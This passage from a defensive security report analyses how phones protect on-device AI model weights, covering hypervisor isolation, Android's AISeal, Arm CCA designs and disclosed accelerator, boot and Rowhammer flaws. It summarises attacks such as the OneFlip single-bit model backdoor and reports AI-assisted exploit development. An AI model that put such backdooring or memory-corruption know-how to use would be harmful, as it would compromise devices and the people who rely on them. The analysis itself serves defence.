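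| Attack | Locked weights only | With a protected camera path | With the decision in the TEE as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the weights so that a stranger matches | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Feed in a stored photo of the owner | Works | Stopped | Stopped |
| Replace the enrolled face or lower the threshold | Works | Works | Stopped |
| Report a match without a matching face | Works | Works | Stopped |
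| Hold a mask or printed photo up to the camera | May work | May work | May work |
| Use the owner's real match to approve something else | Works | Works | Works, unless the TEE also controls what the owner sees |
| Prevent face unlock from running | Works | Works | Works |

Android's rules for biometrics reflect the same dependence on the surrounding system. The Android Open Source Project's *Measure biometric unlock security* assigns a phone's face unlock to a security class based partly on how often it accepts the wrong person or a fake, and partly on whether its data travels through a secure pipeline. The weakest class may use an insecure pipeline, but apps can't rely on face unlock in that class. It may also accept up to 40% of attempts with a given type of fake. Write protection would not reduce this weakness, which lies in the sensor and model. Veridium's *Facial Recognition on Android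 Devices*, documentation from a company that sells login software, adds that only the strongest class can authorise the use of keys in Android's protected key store.

Even with the third design, a compromised OS can deceive the owner. When the owner looks at the phone to unlock it, the OS can send the TEE a payment to approve. The face is genuine, the weights are intact and the TEE performs the comparison correctly, but the owner meant only to unlock the phone. To prevent this, the TEE would have to show the payment on a display that the host can't alter and take the owner's confirmation directly. Farina and colleagues note that giving a pVM secure and efficient access to a touchscreen or GPU is harder than protecting a network connection, which encryption can secure even when the data passes through the host.

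## What shipping phones provide, and what disclosed flaws reveal

Some Android phones have a hypervisor that could prevent the host OS from modifying a model's weights, but as of October 2026, no phone maker appears to have announced using one this way. Google has started moving personal data into protected virtual machines (pVMs) and plans to move models there later. Researchers have disclosed flaws in several parts that protecting the weights would depend on, including accelerators, start-up code and memory chips.

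### Android's rules for protected virtual machines

A manufacturer that offers pVMs has to follow Google's Android Compatibility Definition Document. *Bringing Confidential Computing to Android* (Kuhne, Sridhara and colleagues, 2026) identifies 18 of the document's requirements that affect pVMs, including those on memory isolation, start-up checks and attestation. The paper finds some of the wording ambiguous, including what it means for a pVM to have exclusive use of its memory.

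The bootloader accepts only pVM images signed by Google or the device's vendor, so an app can't supply its own kernel. According to Android, the Microdroid system inside a pVM also won't start if the app's package fails verification. Weights included in the package would therefore get a signature check, but weights downloaded later need a separate check.

When a pVM first starts, it records the hashes and public keys of the images it loads. At later starts, the pVM's stored secrets are available only to images that match this record. An attacker who replaces the software in the pVM should therefore be unable to get the keys to anything the original software encrypted.

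Some of Android's rules hold only while the host OS is uncompromised. For example, only apps signed with the platform key, which belongs to whoever builds the phone's system software, can request permission to create a pVM. A compromised OS can ignore this rule, though it still can't start an unsigned image. The rule restricts honest developers more than attackers, because an app-store assistant can't put its own model in a pVM on an ordinary phone.

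Kuhne and colleagues report that the rules require rollback protection but that Android has no production version of it. A beta version keeps a hash of the pVM's latest state and a version counter in the secure world. Until phones use similar protection, a compromised OS may be able to restore an older model together with the older records used to verify it.

The other gap concerns interrupts, which the host's kernel handles and forwards to the pVM. Android's engineers try to ensure that missing, extra or misrouted interrupts cause only a denial of service. But Moon and colleagues pointed out that a false NPU interrupt can also spoil a model's results. The driver inside the pVM would therefore have to guard against false interrupts.

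Google already uses pVMs for a task related to models. Kuhne and colleagues found a Google service on a Pixel 8 that starts a pVM to generate a key pair for protected downloads. The app containing this service fetches models, among other things, from Google's servers. The pVM does not run a model.

### What pKVM's certificate covers

Dekra, a security testing laboratory, evaluated Android's pKVM hypervisor, which then received a Level 5 certificate under SESIP, the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms. This level includes the most demanding vulnerability analysis and penetration testing in the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation, according to Google's *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software to Achieve Prestigious SESIP Level*. The evaluation covers attacks by skilled, well-funded people who may have inside knowledge and access.

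The hypervisor's certificate is good evidence that it enforces its own memory rules, but weaker evidence that a whole phone protects model weights. Chip makers must meet separate requirements for devices that use DMA, and according to Android, pKVM can't provide confidentiality if they don't. The same restrictions are needed to stop those devices from writing to protected memory. The certificate also doesn't cover the inference runtime, which has to check that the weights are the developer's.

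Google says many trusted execution environments have no formal certificate or only a lower-level one. It plans to require manufacturers to use isolation technology that meets the same standard as pKVM for various security operations, but has not said that these will include protecting model weights.

### AISeal starts with personal data

Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* (2026) listed AISeal among Android 17's features in May 2026, and Google described the design on 7 October. Ang and Jiang (2026) explain in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* that AISeal puts sensitive AI work in a single pVM that several services share. An assistant could query a database of messages and calendar entries there, summarise the day and send only the summary to the host OS.

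The announcement promises that personal data will stay isolated even if an attacker fully compromises the host OS, but it doesn't promise this for model weights. Running foundation models inside AISeal depends on "future integrations" with AICore, the Android system service that manages Gemini Nano, Google's language model for phones.

Two days later, the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad reported in *صندوق أسود داخل هاتفك.. سلاح جوجل الجديد لحماية رسائلك وبياناتك من الاختراق* that Google had begun to roll out the protected storage but had not named the phones that have it. MediaTek has announced support for AISeal in its Dimensity 9600 Pro chip, and Qualcomm's Snapdragon processors will also support it. A phone with a compatible chip may still run its assistant outside the pVM, and Google has given no date for running inference inside it.

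Once AICore runs models in the pVM, the hypervisor will block the host from writing to their weights, even though AISeal's stated purpose is privacy. The pVM will still have to check each model as it loads. It will also need the NPU, and according to Sada El-Balad, Google is working on giving it direct access.

Sharing one pVM saves memory and battery, but it makes security depend more on the software inside. AISeal relies on internal access controls to keep the database, the model and the agents apart. An agent may read emails and web pages written by strangers. If an attacker took over the agent through a flaw in its software, only those controls would protect the weights, because the hypervisor isolates the pVM from the host but does not separate the components inside it.

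AICore's update process makes it harder to block older models. Centrum.cz's *Váš Android může potají držet dvě kopie AI modelu*, citing Google's help pages, reports that a phone may keep the old and new versions of a model for up to three days, so that it can return to the old one if the update causes problems. A runtime that rejects old versions would have to wait until this period ends before raising the minimum version. Until then, a compromised OS could presumably make the phone use the old model by making the new one appear to fail.

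### What Apple and Samsung document

Apple does not appear to have publicly described a write lock on the weights of its running language model. Its sealed system volume protects many system models in storage, and its page table monitor guards the kernel's memory mappings. Neither necessarily stops a compromised kernel from writing to ordinary data pages, which may include weights. Face ID's protected comparison of faces is closer to what a protected model would need, but Apple does not document this protection for models in general.

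Samsung's phones protect the kernel's code and page tables from modification, but the company has not announced the same protection for model weights. Centrum.cz reports that Samsung's chip division works with Google on AICore and Gemini Nano, so Samsung phones might gain protection for Gemini Nano if Google moves AICore into a protected virtual machine (pVM). Samsung's own research on protected models uses newer Arm hardware.

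### Moving pVMs to Arm's newer hardware

Kuhne and colleagues call Android's hypervisor a single point of failure. It alone separates pVMs from the host OS, so a bug that leaves an old permission in place or maps a page twice could expose a model. Their proposed design, Aster, keeps Android in the normal world but runs each pVM as a realm, the protected virtual machine in Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA).

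In CCA, only the firmware at EL3 can change the table that records which world owns each page of memory. An attacker who broke Android's hypervisor would therefore also have to compromise the firmware to write to a model in a realm. CCA normally allows a realm to access the normal world, so Aster adds a second table that stops a pVM from reaching Android's memory.

The researchers compared four ways of placing Android and the pVMs. Running Android as a realm would have required extra management software and required Android's memory to be encrypted. Placing pVMs in TrustZone's secure world would have been awkward because manufacturers normally fix its contents in advance. The chosen arrangement met six of Android's 18 requirements without changes, and the researchers modified it to meet the other 12.

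In Aster, the bootloader in the pVM copies the whole file system into memory the host can't reach, hashes it there and compares the result with the latest hash in secure storage. It decrypts and uses the data only if the hashes match. Model weights should be loaded in the same order, so that the host can't change them between the check and their use. Comparing against the latest hash also rejects older copies. However, a pVM with an eight-gigabyte model would need memory for the whole image and would have to hash all of it at every start. The four applications the researchers tested were far smaller, with programs of at most 146 KB.

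No suitable CCA hardware was available, so Kuhne and colleagues used an emulator and an older Arm board that ran the CCA software without its hardware protection. On the board, the four applications ran 2.2% slower on average than in ordinary pVMs, but the compiler, the heaviest of the four, ran almost 13% slower. Language model inference probably resembles compiling more than generating passwords. Starting a pVM with 1 GB of memory took about 10.4 seconds instead of 2.8, and the researchers attribute most of the increase to transferring pages to the realm. A large model would need many more pages. FlexServe, by contrast, locked 8 GB in little more than half a second by changing stage-2 entries.

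Samsung's researchers have tested AI models on an emulator with Islet, the company's CCA software. In *From Pixels To Agents*, Ozkan and Jeong (2026) explicitly claim that after attestation, the host can't tamper with weights loaded into a confidential virtual machine. They measured up to 10% overhead for inference and up to 90% for loading a model. Mapping the model into the virtual machine during system setup would remove 80% of the loading overhead, but it works only for one fixed model of known size. It would presumably also occupy memory that other apps could use.

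In the talk, Ozkan and Jeong also consider whether an AI agent's stored memory should share a virtual machine with the model. Sharing one is faster and simpler, but separate machines keep an attack on one from spreading directly to the other. AISeal's shared pVM resembles the single-machine design. They also suggest that a public base model could work with confidential adapters sealed to one virtual machine.

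### Accelerators and graphics processors that write for an attacker

A *confused deputy* is a trusted component that uses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. In *Speed Kills*, Danduri and Machiry (2026) looked for confused deputies among AI accelerators from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip. They found that a malicious app could make six of the seven perform privileged operations. They estimate that the problem (CVE-2025-66425) affects over 128 chip designs and over 100 million devices.

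Danduri, in slides also titled *Speed Kills*, traces the problem to design choices made for speed. The accelerator he describes has one set of page tables for all programs, whereas a processor normally has a separate set for each. The accelerator's driver also maps large regions of memory at once. Apps place commands in shared memory, and the accelerator executes them but has no information about which program may use which addresses.

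This weakness can permit writing as well as reading. An app could use it to change another app's weights without first taking over the kernel, so the kernel's separation of apps is not enough to protect a model on an affected device. The study concerns apps that get around the operating system, and doesn't settle whether the accelerator could also write to weights that a hypervisor has locked. That depends on the SMMU, which should block the attempt if it excludes those pages.

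The result also gives little evidence of how common the problem is in phones, because the vendors tested do not include Qualcomm, MediaTek, Apple or Samsung, which make the chips in most phones. It is more relevant to the prototypes, because ASGARD used a Rockchip chip. Danduri and Machiry propose checking an accelerator's memory accesses on demand, which added about 15% to running time in a simulator.

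Samsung devices provide more direct evidence. Jamf's *From graphics driver to root shell* describes how the graphics processor could write to kernel memory despite Samsung's protections. Those protections rely on stage-2 faults to guard memory, but the graphics processor's DMA writes don't trigger these faults, so the hypervisor could not detect these writes. The devices had an SMMU, but its settings let the graphics processor reach the kernel's physical memory.

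This flaw would expose model weights in the same way if a phone locked them with stage-2 entries alone. It confirms that the DMA problem exists in real products and shows that having an SMMU is not enough. Samsung's kernel protection is separate from pKVM, so the flaw is not a failure of the certified hypervisor, but a phone that runs pKVM also depends on correct SMMU settings.

Graphics drivers have had similar flaws. *GPU DDK*, an advisory from the graphics processor designer Imagination Technologies, describes a flaw that let an ordinary app make the graphics processor write to arbitrary pages of physical memory (CVE-2025-58409). Mondoo's *GPU DDK* records another that allowed improper writes to shared buffers marked as read-only. The second flaw is especially relevant to a runtime that gives an accelerator its weights in such a buffer, because if only the driver enforces the read-only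 setting, a driver bug can remove the protection. A hypervisor could add a second barrier by also making the pages read-only in the SMMU.

### The MediaTek flaw and other failures below Android

Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency hardware wallets, found a flaw in phones that combine a MediaTek processor with Trustonic's trusted execution environment. About one in four Android phones has this combination. According to TechRadar's *'Smartphones were never designed to be vaults'*, Ledger's researchers connected a switched-off CMF Phone 1 by USB and obtained its root keys before Android loaded. They could then decrypt its storage and recover the PIN, all in less than a minute.

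MediaTek's *Product Security Bulletin* (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2026-20435, though TechRadar gives the number as CVE-2025-20435. The bulletin describes a logic error in the preloader, which runs early in start-up. The error lets an attacker read the device's unique identifiers. MediaTek rated it medium and knew of no active exploitation. Tenable's *CVE-2026-20435* (2026) states that an attacker needs physical access, and rates the impact on confidentiality as high and on integrity as none. MediaTek sent phone makers a fix in January 2026, two months before it published the bulletin.

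This flaw therefore lets an attacker read secrets but not write to protected weights. It could still affect integrity indirectly, because a phone that trains an adapter for its owner needs a secret key to authenticate it. An attacker who obtains that key could create a false adapter that passes the check. The developer's signature on the main model would remain secure, because the phone has only the public key for checking it. The stolen keys could also expose confidential weights if the encryption of those weights depends on them.

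The choice of chip affects this risk. Android Authority notes that Pixels, iPhones and many Snapdragon devices keep sensitive information in a dedicated security processor, separate from the main chip. This processor is suited to protecting keys and small records, such as a model's minimum version number, but it would not hold gigabytes of weights.

A different MediaTek flaw would let an attacker change the hypervisor and everything it protects. Particle News' brief summary, *Ledger Discloses Unpatchable Boot-ROM Flaw in MediaTek Dimensity 7300*, reports that Ledger's researchers used electromagnetic interference during start-up to gain control at EL3, the level where code can make such changes. The error is in permanent code on the chip, so an update can't remove it. MediaTek considers such attacks outside what this consumer chip is meant to protect against, and TZ-LLM and FlexServe similarly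 exclude physical attackers.

Other disclosures also concern layers below the kernel. In *When vendor1 meets vendor2*, Rossi Bellom and Neveu (2024) used two flaws in the secure monitor of a Samsung device with a MediaTek chip to leak secrets from the secure world. A separate flaw let them write to the phone's storage without authentication. An attacker with such access could replace a stored model, but a signature check at loading would reject the replacement. The New Indian Express reports that the security company Kaspersky found a flaw in the permanent start-up code of several Qualcomm chips, and that the flaw could in some cases give an attacker full control of the device. Such an attacker could presumably disable a lock on the weights.

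| Flaw | What the attacker starts with | Could the attacker write to weights locked by a hypervisor? |
|---|---|---|
| Danduri and Machiry's accelerator flaws | A malicious app | Only if the SMMU leaves those pages open to the accelerator |
| Jamf's Samsung graphics bypass | Control of the graphics processor's memory writes | Yes, if the lock relies on stage 2 alone |
| Imagination's physical memory flaw | An ordinary app | Only if the SMMU leaves those pages open to the graphics processor |
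| MediaTek's CVE-2026-20435 | The phone in hand | No; it reveals identifiers and keys |
| Ledger's Dimensity 7300 flaw | The phone and laboratory equipment | Yes, by taking control of EL3 |
| Rossi Bellom and Neveu's monitor flaws | Control of the phone's start-up software | Not shown; they leaked secrets |

### Rowhammer changes memory without a write

A memory chip stores each bit as an electrical charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes every cell, typically every 32 or 64 milliseconds. To read data, the chip must activate the whole row that contains it. Activating one row many times in quick succession makes cells in neighbouring rows leak faster. If a cell loses or gains enough charge before its next refresh, the chip reads its bit as the opposite value and preserves the error.

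Page permissions don't prevent Rowhammer attacks because they only control requests to read or write particular addresses. The attacker accesses only rows they are allowed to use and never writes to the victim's page, so the stage-2 table and the SMMU allow every request. CCA's ownership table has the same limitation because it also checks requests. A model can therefore change in use after passing its hash check, even while it remains locked.

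The OneFlip attack can put a backdoor in some models by changing one bit. Johnivan (2025), in *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable*, reported that nobody had yet seen the attack outside research. A compromised OS can overwrite unlocked weights directly, but locking them would give it a reason to try OneFlip.

The page tables are also at risk because they sit in the same kind of memory. In an Arm stage-2 entry, the two access bits are 01 for read-only and 11 for read and write, so a single flip from 0 to 1 would make a read-only page writable. A flip in the entry's physical address could instead make the model read a different page.

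According to The Hacker News (2026), *GPUBreach*, a 2026 attack on NVIDIA graphics cards, let a program without special rights corrupt the card's page tables by flipping bits in its memory. The program could then read and write any of the card's memory, and it used flaws in NVIDIA's driver to take control of the main system. The attack worked even with the IOMMU, these computers' equivalent of an SMMU, turned on. Graphics cards use different memory from phones, so the experiment shows that such an attack is possible in principle, but not how easily it would work on a phone.

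Virtual machines don't prevent Rowhammer attacks either. *Cascade* (2026), a paper on combined attacks against AI systems, cites 2016 work on such attacks between virtual machines. It also cites *Phoenix*, a 2026 attack on DDR5, the memory in recent computers.

Phones use low-power versions of these memory types. In 2016, researchers used a Rowhammer attack called Drammer to gain full control of Android phones from an app without permissions. Memory makers responded with target row refresh, which tracks rows that are activated unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. Researchers later found access patterns that escaped this tracking, including on some phones. Newer chips may also correct single-bit errors internally, which hides isolated flips but can fail when several occur close together. There appears to be no public measurement of how well the memory in the newest phones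 would protect a language model's weights.

The way a phone reserves memory may affect its exposure to Rowhammer. When a model occupies one contiguous region, it is mostly the rows at the edges that lie next to memory the host can use. FlexServe accepts scattered pages that the host selects, so many more rows could lie next to memory the attacker controls. Its speed on a busy phone may therefore come with greater exposure, though nobody has tested this.

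A phone could leave unused guard rows around sensitive memory. This would waste a lot of memory if the weights were scattered, but it would be easier for the stage-2 tables that protect them. With one eight-byte entry for each of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,966,080 pages, the entries take up only 15 MiB.

Hardware could also check memory as the processor reads it. Aster's design calls for encryption with integrity protection, so that the memory system rejects data that has changed since the last authorised write. This should also detect Rowhammer bit flips, although Kuhne and colleagues propose it as a defence against physical attacks. They had no hardware with this feature, so they could implement only the software around it.

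### Weighing the certificate against the flaws

Dekra tested the hypervisor, and the flaws above are mostly in other parts of the phone: accelerators, graphics drivers, SMMU settings, start-up code, secure-world firmware and memory chips. None is a bug in pKVM, so they don't contradict the certificate, but they show that an attacker can sometimes avoid the certified part. Jamf's finding is the clearest example because the attack got past another hypervisor's memory protection on real phones.

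Neither laboratory evaluations nor disclosed flaws show how often phones' protections fail. When a laboratory fails to break a system in one evaluation, the manufacturer still doesn't know how many flaws remain. Six of the seven accelerators that Danduri and Machiry examined were vulnerable, but the seven were not a random sample from phones in use. Counts of affected devices measure exposure, and an affected phone may never be attacked. For the MediaTek flaw, Tenable lists a 0.021% predicted probability that attackers will use it in the next 30 days, which doesn't estimate how often a phone's protections fail.

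pKVM has had serious flaws of its own. Google's Android Security Bulletin for December 2025 lists several critical ones, including CVE-2025-48623, CVE-2025-48637 and CVE-2025-48638, that could let an attacker gain higher privileges. A flaw of this kind might let a compromised OS undo a lock on the weights, so the certificate is no guarantee that the hypervisor is free of dangerous bugs. pKVM's small size still makes careful review practical, and Android supports research that aims to prove its isolation properties mathematically. So far, attackers have had little reason to break it for the sake of a model, since phones don't yet appear to keep valuable models behind it. That could change if AISeal begins to run assistants that handle people's messages and payments.

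Finding flaws may also be getting easier. The New Indian Express reports that the security company Calif used Anthropic's Mythos model to help develop a working exploit against macOS protections within five days. Google's threat analysts have also reported what they call the first confirmed case of a previously unknown flaw being exploited with AI assistance in real attacks. An evaluation against today's skilled attackers may therefore become outdated while a phone is still in use, particularly for flaws in permanent code that the manufacturer can't repair.
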